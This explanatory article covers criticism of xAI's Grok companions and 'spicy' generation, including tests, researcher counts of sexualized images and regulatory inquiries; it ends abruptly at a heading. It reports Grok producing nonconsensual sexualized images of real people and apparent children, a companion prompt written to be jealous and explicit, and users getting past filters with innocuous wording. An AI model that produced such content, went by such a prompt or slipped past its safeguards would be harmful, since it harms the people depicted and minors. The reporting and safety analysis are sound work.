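# Criticism of xAI's Grok companions and "spicy" image and video generation

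## What did xAI release, and how do the features work?

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It answers questions, writes text and code, holds spoken conversations, and makes pictures and video. People use it through its own app and website or inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok animated characters for users to chat and flirt with, including Ani, a sexualized anime girlfriend. Within weeks, it added an image and video generator with a setting called "spicy". Over the winter of 2025–26, users had Grok produce very large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Much of the argument since then has been about seemingly minor product details, such as where a finished picture appears and whether the person who posted the original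 photo is notified.

### The companies and the pitch

xAI develops Grok, and X Corp. runs X. The ownership is easiest to follow in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. On March 28, 2025, the two firms became sister companies under one holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp. On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX became that holding company's direct parent.

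xAI then changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, and in October Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported that Musk would make it SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". The company's full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. The launches of 2025 all happened under the older name, xAI, which remains the clearer one to use.

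*Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI's launch post, said the chatbot had "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". That promise concerned text, but Musk has since taken a similar line on images. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, he said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, while Google and OpenAI distance their generators from explicit material. To apply that rule, Grok has to distinguish invented people from real ones and adults from teenagers.

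### The features, in order

Grok first generated images using FLUX.1, a model from Black Forest Labs. xAI announced that it was experimenting with the model in *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), posted on August 13, 2024. The feature worked only inside X. Early concerns were about politics. With a US election three months away, Fortune (2024) warned of fake pictures on a mass scale, though its reporter also found that the generator seemed to have "a few significant boundaries".

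On December 9, 2024, xAI switched to its own image model, Aurora. In *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), the company advertised Aurora's realistic portraits of people and said users would soon be able to give the model a picture to edit. The sample edit turned a cat into an anime cat.

In March 2025 xAI began letting people request pictures by tagging @Grok, Grok's account on X, which replies in public. About a month later, some eight months before the outcry, the account could edit pictures as well. By April 2025 at the latest, users of X's phone app could also press and hold a picture in a post to have Grok alter it, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025).

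xAI released the companions on July 14, 2025. Musk announced them on X as a feature for subscribers to SuperGrok, xAI's paid plan, Gizmodo reported. A companion is an animated character with a set personality. Users talk to it by voice or text in the Grok app. The first two were Ani and a rude red panda named Rudy. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* mentioned two upcoming companions, a male character called Chad and an unnamed woman.

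Each character's personality comes from instructions that xAI wrote. Ani's instructions, quoted in MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, call for sexually explicit behavior once the user has engaged with her enough. xAI also built game-like features around the conversation. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the app between November 2025 and January 2026. It reported in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that users raise a "relationship level" by spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes", and unlock clothing for it by keeping up streaks. The app also sends notifications that invite users back.

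Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator and editor, came next. The Canadian commissioner dates the new model to July 2025, when it replaced Aurora everywhere Grok made pictures. The video tool reached subscribers around the start of August, and Musk encouraged people to think of it as "AI Vine", after a defunct app for very short videos, according to TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*. At launch, Grok Imagine could not make a video from text alone. A user typed a description to get a still image in a photorealistic, animated or anime style, and could then turn it into a 15-second clip. The user chose one of four presets for the clip, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. Spicy mode produces sexualized or partly nude results.

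The "Spicy" preset leaves the details of a clip to the software, whereas a user who writes a description has to ask for nudity. Later versions accepted more kinds of input. Grok Imagine 1.0 took text together with images or existing video and edited the footage according to written instructions, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

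The last feature xAI added was an "Edit Image" button, which it put on pictures across X on December 23 and 24, 2025, including pictures that other people had posted. Musk promoted it on December 25 with a video in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple. The button was on by default, people who had posted photos got no notice of edits, and nobody could opt out, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Many complaints soon appeared on X that users were altering photos of women and children, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026).

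X took a tamer approach in April 2026, when it added a photo editor to the box where users compose their own posts. The editor lets users describe a change in writing and have Grok make it. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* compared the editor to the one in Google Photos.

### Three ways to reach Grok

A user can reach Grok by three routes, and the Canadian commissioner treated them as distinct products:

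- The @Grok account, which xAI operates. A user tags it in a thread on X and it answers in the same thread.
- Grok on X, a chatbot inside the X platform, which X Corp. provides to anyone with an X account.
- Standalone Grok, the separate app and website, which xAI operates and which has settings and features that the versions on X lack.

Only the @Grok account publishes by default. When someone asks it for a picture in a public thread, it posts the picture there. What a user makes in Grok on X or in Standalone Grok stays private unless the user shares a link to it or posts the file. xAI told the commissioner that the @Grok account involves no new data processing and only combines two existing services, making the content and posting it automatically. That is technically accurate, but automatic posting means that the request, the altored photo and the person in it can all end up in one public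 conversation, often under that person's own post.

The "Edit Image" button works differently from the @Grok account, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve photos on X. Clicking the button took the user to Standalone Grok at grok.com, where the edit was made out of public view. The user then chose whether to download the result or post it on X.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) does not cover Grok on X, where users agree to X's terms instead.

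### How an edit keeps the face

xAI described Aurora as a model that predicts the next token from a mixture of text and image data. A token is a small unit of data, here either a fragment of a word or a code for part of a picture. In a system of this kind an edit goes roughly as follows. The software converts the user's photo into tokens and puts them next to the words of the request. The model then produces the tokens of a new picture one after another, and at each step it can draw on the original photo, the request and whatever it has produced so far. Where the request leaves something alone, the likeliest next token is one that reproduces the photo, so the face, the lighting and the background carry over. Where the request calls for a change, the model fills the space with something plausible, on the pattern of the billions of examples in its training data.

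If someone asks the model to take the clothes off a person in a photo, it invents the body, because the photo holds no information about what is under the clothes. The model also redraws the face, so the likeness can change. With a weak model, the eyes or jaw shift a little, and the result looks like a similar but different person. Some other editors avoid this by keeping every pixel outside a chosen area unchanged and redrawing only the inside.

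Grok Imagine reduced that drift. The commissioner singled out one improvement over Aurora, that edited pictures kept the facial likeness of the original. The findings do not explain the technique, so the steps above describe Aurora better than Grok Imagine. Keeping the likeness improves the product for most uses, but it also makes the person in a sexualized edit recognizable. Canadian privacy law protects information about "an identifiable individual", and the commissioner concluded that a fake appearing to show a particular person counts as that person's information even though its content is false.

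Such a picture is a deepfake, a realistic synthetic image, video or recording that appears to show a real person. The commissioner used a broader definition that also includes fictional people and things. Undressing, or nudification, means using AI to alter a photo of a clothed person so that they appear naked or in revealing clothing.

Non-consensual intimate imagery is a wider category, covering sexual or intimate pictures of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Legal definitions are narrower than the everyday meaning. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish AI-generated "intimate" imagery without consent, but lawyers typically interpret "intimate" as nude, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, another DeepLearning.AI article, so the law may not cover an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini. Child sexual abuse material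 is sexual imagery of minors, and many laws include AI-generated images. Researchers who count pictures often use a looser label, "sexualized image", which includes people in underwear or swimwear, so their counts can include legal images.

### Safeguards and the written rules

A company can try to stop abuse of an image generator at several points. It can filter requests, refusing those that contain forbidden words or, in better versions of the filter, a forbidden meaning. Word lists are cheap and fast, but they fail when a user asks for the same thing in other terms. The company can also check the finished picture with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts content into categories, and block the picture before the user sees it if it seems to show, say, nudity or a child. This catches requests that sounded innocent, but the classifier has to estimate age and realism from pixels, so it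 will block some acceptable pictures and miss some prohibited ones.

Hash matching checks pictures against known abuse images. Child-protection bodies keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from those images. The software computes the code for a picture and looks for it on the list. This is good at catching a user who uploads a known image, but it does little against a newly generated one, since no list has an entry for it.

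xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had all three before the trouble of December 2025. It listed filters on inputs and outputs, including classifiers that check for key words such as "child", as well as content moderation, the database of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and other hash lists. X Corp. pointed to its content policies, its reporting channels and its procedures for removing posts. The list leaves open how strict each filter was, which is what decides whether it works. Neither company checked whether the person in a photo had agreed to the edit. Under the 2026 terms the user vouches for that, by promising to have obtained all necessary consents.

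Age checks are meant to keep minors away from adult features. xAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until they are 18. In the terms that Common Sense Media read in January 2026, the company also warned that Grok might produce "sexual situations". The reviewers found that the website did not check age at all and that the app asked users to state their own age. Someone who gave an age under 18 got the default chat, two children's voice modes and one companion, a milder red panda called Good Rudi.

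xAI's written rules serve mostly as grounds for removing content or closing an account after a violation. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January 2 of that year, prohibits "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and "The sexualization or exploitation of children". xAI also undertook to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. xAI had therefore banned pornographic pictures of real people well before it launched spicy mode. It is much less clear whether the ban covered a photo of a real woman whom Grok had put in a bikini or underwear, because few people would call that picture pornographic.

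SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, 2026, closed the gap in the company's written rules by forbidding "Undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context.

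## What did tests of the companions and spicy mode find, and who objected?

Journalists and campaigners tried the companion Ani within days of its launch in July 2025, and a reporter tried spicy mode almost as soon as it came out. Most of these tests were done by one person with a phone, but outsiders had little other evidence. According to Futurism, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, complained that xAI had not published a system card for Grok. Developers normally use this document to describe their safety testing.

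### How Ani works

Before a conversation begins, the Grok app gives the language model a page of instructions about who Ani is. On launch day, an X user posted what they claimed was the text, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website later exposed the instructions for several characters, including Ani, so the posted text is probably genuine.

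One copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes Ani as a 22-year-old who grew up in a forgettable town and has a small dog. It casts her as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a codependent relationship, possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". The model is instructed not to talk like an assistant, to be sexually explicit and take the initiative most of the time, and to avoid asking whether the user is comfortable with a subject, because that "feels unnatural".

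The app also keeps a score of the relationship. When Desmarais asked Grok about Ani for *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*, it described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether she blushes or sends a heart. IBTimes UK reported that she appears in lingerie at level three. MediaPost reported that the explicit talk also depended on engagement, but the leaked copy contains no such condition, so the score may have controlled Ani's clothing more than her speech.

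Within two days of the companions' launch, Grok was the most popular app in Japan, according to *In a lonely world, widespread AI chatbots and 'companions'* (Boerma, 2025).

### The first tests

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US group that campaigns against pornography and sex trafficking, had an employee download the app. Before the employee had switched on the character's adult mode, and with "minimal testing", Ani described herself as a child and went along with violent sexual themes. *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions*, by two NCOSE executives, says that Ani would also play along with fantasies that had a childlike motif. "Minimal testing" does not specify how hard the employee had to push. The leaked instructions may explain Ani's responses, since they give her age as 22 but do not tell the model to refuse when a user asks her to be younger.

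In a column republished by TechCentral, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson described telling Ani that she was a 44-year-old mother of three. Ani kept calling her "babe" and "handsome". Ani also kept flirting after Olson restarted it and claimed to be a boy in second grade, which would mean he was seven or eight.

A third report came from a user on X, who could still reach Ani with Kids Mode on, a setting parents can enable to make the app safer. The same user wrote that the app did intervene when they claimed to be underage or asked Ani to be, according to The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's 'pornified' AI companion*. One post is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, xAI had some filter for talk about age, at least in Kids Mode, and that filter either did not run in the ordinary app or missed what NCOSE's employee typed.

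Apple rated the app 12+ at the time. Grok told Desmarais that children could not get the adult version of Ani because it required age authentication. But a chatbot's description of its own product is poor evidence, and NCOSE found no meaningful age check.

Haley McNamara, a senior vice president at NCOSE, called on X to remove Ani. The group also started a petition and urged its supporters to contact Apple. X did not answer The Christian Post's request for comment. Within a week of the launch, Musk announced on X that xAI would make "Baby Grok", an app with child-friendly content. Six months later, Common Sense Media's list of ways to access Grok included no such app.

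### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media finished the most thorough test of the companions on January 22, 2026, and gave an overall rating of "Unacceptable". Its testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried the iPhone app, the website and the @Grok account, on free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off. In the app, they gave true ages on some accounts and false ones on others. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks (tricks to defeat a model's safeguards) that most teenagers would not know.

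In long conversations with teen accounts, Good Rudi, the companion for users who say they are under 18, began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content, even in Kids Mode. This is the finding that is hardest for xAI to explain away. Teenagers did not have to lie about their age to get this content. Each character has its own voice, so the change of voice suggests a more basic fault than the drift from instructions that is common in long chatbot conversations. The app may have failed to track which character it was running.

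Other safeguards relied on users telling the truth. Grok sometimes asked whether a tester was 18 and accepted yes as an answer. Mentions of high school and teachers did not change its behavior.

Common Sense Media is not a neutral judge of the whole category, since it had already advised that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In October 2026 it also gave its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", to OpenAI's product for teenagers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). It argues that Grok is worse because its failures combine: a Kids Mode that does not work, pervasive explicit material, and a social network on which users can immediately share the results.

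Access by minors is the best-supported objection. Separate testers, using different methods six months apart, got sexual or flirtatious replies while posing as children. How to respond is more contentious. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues against age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans for chatbots, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. Grok is a difficult case for that position because its Kids Mode, a parental control, failed.

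### Childlike looks, women and adult freedom

NCOSE also objected that Ani looks like "a very young anime girl". How young she looks is partly a matter of judgment, since she has pigtails and enormous eyes but an adult figure, and xAI's instructions make her an adult. The employee's test is stronger evidence than her appearance, because the character described herself as a child during the test.

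McNamara also argued that Ani "breeds sexual entitlement" by giving users a woman who caters to their demands, and that the character perpetuates the objectification of girls and women. None of the tests measured this, which would require studying whether boys who use Ani come to treat girls differently. The leaked instructions slightly weaken the claim that Ani caters to users, since they tell her to turn cold when a user is rude. But they support the narrower point that xAI wrote a girlfriend who wants sex most of the time and does not ask whether the user is comfortable.

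The main defense of Ani is that she is fictional and adults may enjoy sexual fiction. No real person's consent is at stake, and Musk's comparison with R-rated films fits her well enough. Some customers want xAI to go further. Gizmodo obtained consumer complaints about Grok through a freedom-of-information request, and *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’* (Novak, 2026) takes its headline from one user's demand. In October 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of xAI's competitor OpenAI, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, but OpenAI then postponed the change.

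This defense justifies offering sexual fiction to adults, but not putting Ani in an app that Apple rated 12+. Adults would still have a right to sexual fiction if xAI verified ages instead of taking users' word for their age.

### Does Ani make people dependent?

Barak, quoted in Futurism, objected that companion mode is designed to magnify the worst problems that chatbots already have with emotional dependence. He had hesitated to comment because he works for a competitor. There is good evidence about the design he criticized. The instructions call for jealousy, and companion mode also has relationship levels, streaks and notifications. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*, the reporter came back after a break and Ani told him that time moved slowly without him. Common Sense Media's testers saw companions compare themselves with the user's real friends, and one companion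 agreed at once to talk all night.

Much of this is standard for companion apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular ones, including Replika and Nomi but not Grok. The researchers followed a script from sign-up to canceling a paid subscription and recorded "dark patterns", interface features that benefit the company at the user's expense. All five apps had many of them, and levels and erotica were also common. xAI added these existing methods to a general-purpose chatbot that teenagers might use for homework.

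Whether such features make people dependent is a separate question, and the research is mixed. None of the following studies looked at Ani.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and moved toward using them for company and sharing more about themselves. People who used them more heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

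The effects were small. Through continued use, an increase of one standard deviation in early engagement was associated with a decrease of only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same follow-up, so people with little company may have turned to chatbots more. Romantic or intimate partners made up less than 4% of the relationships users described, which limits how well the findings apply to a character like Ani.

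*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes an experiment that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, three weeks is short, and assigned users may differ from people who seek out a companion because they are lonely. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), companions can relieve loneliness for a while, especially when users feel heard, but lonely people who keep using them can drift further from the people around them.

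On present evidence, xAI built Ani to encourage attachment, and nobody has shown how often she succeeds or how much harm follows.

### The US inquiry into companion chatbots

xAI may hold data that would help answer this, such as how long people talk to Ani and how many come back. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered xAI and six other companies to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. The others included OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer. The FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm to children before and after release, and how they enforce their age limits. Each of these questions bears on Ani.

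The FTC issued the orders under its 6(b) power, which lets it carry out studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The study was still under way in June 2026, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the companies were cooperating and data was arriving. He told MLex (2026) that he expected to publish "sometime next year" and that such studies usually take about five years. The results will also inform the agency's enforcement strategy, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

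### The Taylor Swift test

Spicy mode raised a different problem because it could depict real people. Reporter Jess Weatherbed tested it in August 2025 on an iPhone with a $30 SuperGrok subscription and described the results in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She asked for pictures of Taylor Swift enjoying herself at a music festival and did not mention nudity. Grok returned more than 30 images, some of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. Weatherbed opened one in which Swift wore a skirt and a halter top, tapped the button that makes a video, chose "spicy" and confirmed her own birth year. The resulting clip depicted Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing topless.

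When Weatherbed directly requested nude pictures of Swift, or of people in general, the app returned blank squares. It made photorealistic pictures of children and offered the spicy option for them, but choosing that option added only ordinary movement.

The block on nudity therefore applied at the first stage, the still image. A word filter would not work at the video stage, because xAI's software adds the undressing without the user asking for it. The results with children suggest that xAI could adjust the video stage according to who was in the picture. It had not done this reliably for real adults. In Swift's case, even a crude filter for names could have helped, since Weatherbed had typed the singer's name.

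Weatherbed and her colleagues picked Swift on purpose. Sexual deepfakes of the singer had spread on X in January 2024, and X had temporarily blocked searches for her name. Weatherbed told BBC News they had assumed Swift would be "first on the list" if xAI protected any celebrity.

One reporter's session can prove that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. By Weatherbed's account, the preset was erratic. In some clips Swift only swayed or gestured at her clothes, while in several she took most of them off. The BBC could not verify the results independently, but other outlets got similar ones. InsideHook's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Generating Deepfake Nudes of Celebrities* says that Deadline, a few hours after The Verge, tried neutral requests that placed celebrities on a red carpet, beginning with Scarlett Johansson. Gizmodo also got explicit clips of famous women, along with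 some blurred videos and a notice reading "video moderated". So there was some check on the finished video by then, but it let a good deal of explicit material through.

The age check was even weaker. The app asked for a date of birth once and did not ask for proof, although UK law had required robust age checks for pornography since late July. Ofcom, the British media regulator, told BBC News that the rules cover AI tools that can generate pornography.

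### Was it "by design"?

RAINN, a large US organization against sexual violence, responded with a statement titled *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. The statement relied on The Verge's test, and RAINN did no testing of its own. In it, Megan Cutter, RAINN's chief of victim services, called the harm a "digital assault" that adds shame and exposure to betrayal. The same month, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate spicy mode.

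Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft a British ban on pornographic deepfakes, made the most quoted accusation, telling BBC News, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design." She said that producing sexual content without a sexual request shows the misogynistic bias of much AI technology. Testing that claim would require running pictures of men through the same steps, and The Verge reported no such comparison. She also said the company could have prevented such content but chose not to, and later told Dazed that Musk and X had openly set out to have fewer guardrails than their competitors.

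The second argument is much stronger because it doesn't require showing that anyone at xAI wanted videos of Taylor Swift undressing. The company built a button for sexualized video and offered it on pictures of recognizable women. With a few taps, users could break xAI's own written policy against pornographic likenesses.

Musk called the release an early beta "optimized for maximum fun", according to eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett*, and said users had made more than 34 million images within days. Beta status explains some minor flaws, but it is a weak excuse for lacking a dependable block on images of the celebrity whose deepfakes had already caused a crisis on X.

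The adult-freedom defense does not cover Swift either, because she is a real person who took no part in making the content. xAI could in principle allow nudes of invented people and block those of real ones, but it would have to make that distinction millions of times, while a company that bans all sexual content can use a blunter filter. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider (2025) that without a hard line a company faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". xAI announced no comparable limit on images of real people until January 15, 2026, when it restricted what the @Grok account could do to their photos. Common Sense Media found that a free account could still produce revealing deepfakes.

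## How did Grok come to undress people on X, and on what scale?

Users were asking the @Grok account to undress women months before xAI restricted it. Reports that users were having it replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie began in May 2025, a few weeks after xAI let the account edit photos. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) traced the habit to years of similar abuse on the platform. The requests increased after spicy mode launched in August and escalated throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

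### The surge in late December

Most of the images that caused the outcry came from the @Grok account's public replies. Many reports blame the "Edit Image" button, which xAI added on December 23 and 24, but that button sent users to grok.com. The timing doesn't fit the button very well either. In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, a period that includes the button's first week. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

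The button may still have helped by making people aware that Grok would edit strangers' photos. But the jump coincided with posts from Musk. On December 31 he shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. The trend had started before then. His companies X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had learned on December 28 that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, and had begun investigating that day. It is not clear whether Musk knew about the investigation when he joked about bikini edits three days later.

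@Grok's public replies also helped the trend spread. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1 for *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. In at least a quarter of all the posts, users asked for a picture. Someone using an ordinary undressing app has to find the app and then somewhere to post the result. On X, Grok posted the picture as a public reply, so the victim's followers could see it at once and anyone could copy the request to get a similar one.

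Accounts differ on how hard users had to try to get Grok to undress people. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, and some users did. But AI Forensics found that direct requests worked too. Such requests are easy to filter, so either xAI had no working filter for this kind of edit or it had decided to allow it. xAI plausibly chose to allow bikini edits, because its policy at the time banned only "pornographic" likenesses of real people.

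### The people in the pictures

Bouchaud found recognizable public figures in only 6% of about 20,000 Grok images, and women made up 81% of the people shown in minimal clothing. The better-known targets ranged from OnlyFans performers to a deputy prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said users had altered her photos, including one from her childhood.

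Some requests seem meant to degrade people as much as to sexualize them. Futurism (2026) reported that in early January, users began having Grok put women, including a Jewish Holocaust survivor, in bikinis with swastikas. Bouchaud also found teenagers who had posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit. Male users then replied with sexual or humiliating requests about the same photos, and Grok carried them out.

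"I didn’t give you my permission," one woman wrote to Grok on January 5, in a post quoted by Conger and colleagues. Research on intimate deepfakes in general links them to psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and finds that victims often withdraw from online spaces for fear of more harassment, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). A woman shown in an invented bikini may be affected differently from one shown in an invented sex scene, though few victims of earlier deepfakes received the picture as a reply.

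### First reactions from Musk and xAI

On January 2, Musk wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. By then Grok's account had apologized for a sexualized image of two young girls that Grok generated on December 28. Another of the account's posts, quoted by Fatimah, read "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." But Grok generated the apology at a user's request, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026), so it is weak evidence of what xAI knew or was doing. Ars Technica could find no official acknowledgment from xAI, X's safety account or Musk.

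In his first serious statement, on January 3, Musk put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." Three days later Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced record engagement on X without mentioning the images. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that on January 22 xAI's press address was still sending the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies."

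On January 14, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." Most of the pictures of children that researchers had found on X showed them in swimwear or other revealing clothes, so his claim did not address those pictures. Material from standalone Grok casts more doubt on his claim. AI Forensics reviewed about 2,000 user conversations with it that month, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and reported some to the French authorities because the people in them appeared to be minors.

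### Four ways of counting

Four groups tried to measure the surge on X. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk had sued over earlier research, classified a random sample with an OpenAI model. Bouchaud used a Google model and checked 100 images by hand. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, tracked @Grok's posts for 24 hours, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

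| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted from December 31 to January 8 |
| CCDH | December 29 – January 8 | 20,000, at random | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | About 20,000 | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
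| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | @Grok's posts that day | Sexually suggestive or undressed | About 6,700 an hour |

The difference between 1.8 million and 3 million probably comes more from definitions than from error. Conger and colleagues left out men and children and called their figure conservative. Their estimate averages about 200,000 images a day, CCDH's about 270,000 and Oh's about 160,000. These figures are close for counts with such different methods, and it is safe to say that @Grok was posting well over 100,000 sexualized images a day at the peak.

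Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, TechSpot reported, but this figure fits the Times data less well. Together with her hourly count, it implies about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, less than half the Times average. She may have captured only part of the account's output.

None of the four counts shows how many of the people had consented. CCDH did not look at the requests, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with images of people Grok had invented, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. The total would also include images of users who put themselves in a bikini, as Musk did. Bouchaud's figures on replies suggest that strangers' photos were a large share, but those figures cover every kind of mention, including ordinary questions.

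Comparisons with other sources of deepfakes need care for a similar reason. Oh found that Grok's hourly output was far higher than that of the leading deepfake websites. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on one board of the forum 4chan over 41 days, or about 590 a day. Grok produced far more images, but they were much milder on average, because that study counted sexually explicit material while a large part of Grok's public output showed people in swimwear or underwear.

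All of these counts also cover only X. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes made in Standalone Grok, where the most explicit material was.

### How many images of children?

CCDH's most quoted figure is an estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days. The group found 101 such images in its sample of 20,000, or about 0.5%, according to the table reprinted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling that count up to the roughly 4.62 million images @Grok posted in the period gives about 23,300.

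Another random sample of the same size would have contained a slightly different number. For something this rare, the standard error of the count is close to its square root, here about 10. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from 81 to 121 images in the sample, which scales up to roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH did not give this range, which is calculated from its counts. The same calculation for all sexualized images gives a margin of only about 30,000 either side of 3 million.

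Classification error is harder to assess than sampling error. CCDH's classifier had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber. F1 combines the share of flagged images that belong in the category with the share of images in the category that the software flags. CCDH staff also looked at every picture the software had marked as showing a child and kept those in which the person was clearly a minor. This would have removed most false alarms but would not have recovered children whom the software took for adults, so the method probably undercounts images of children.

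Age is also hard to judge from a picture. A 16-year-old can look 20, and Grok may have changed the face or body. Unless researchers trace the original photo, they can only judge how old someone looks. The 23,000 excludes about 9,900 cartoon images of children, which CCDH counted separately.

The definition is broad enough to include swimwear, so 23,000 is not an estimate of illegal images. Unlike with images of adults, though, there is no question of whether the person shown consented, because a child cannot consent to being depicted this way.

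Bouchaud found a lower rate. A hand count turned up 30 images of girls in minimal clothing, which would correspond to about 7,000 among CCDH's 4.62 million images. The Google model classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of those were presumably harmless. CCDH counted 101 images in a sample of the same size as Bouchaud's. Chance alone cannot explain that difference, but Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge and was not drawn at random, and CCDH also counted sexual poses. A fair reading is that @Grok publicly posted thousands of sexualized images of apparent children, and quite possibly more than 20,000.

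Engadget reported that 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, the picture often remained available at its direct web address.

### What xAI changed

The companies gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada an account of their response, which can be combined with public announcements:

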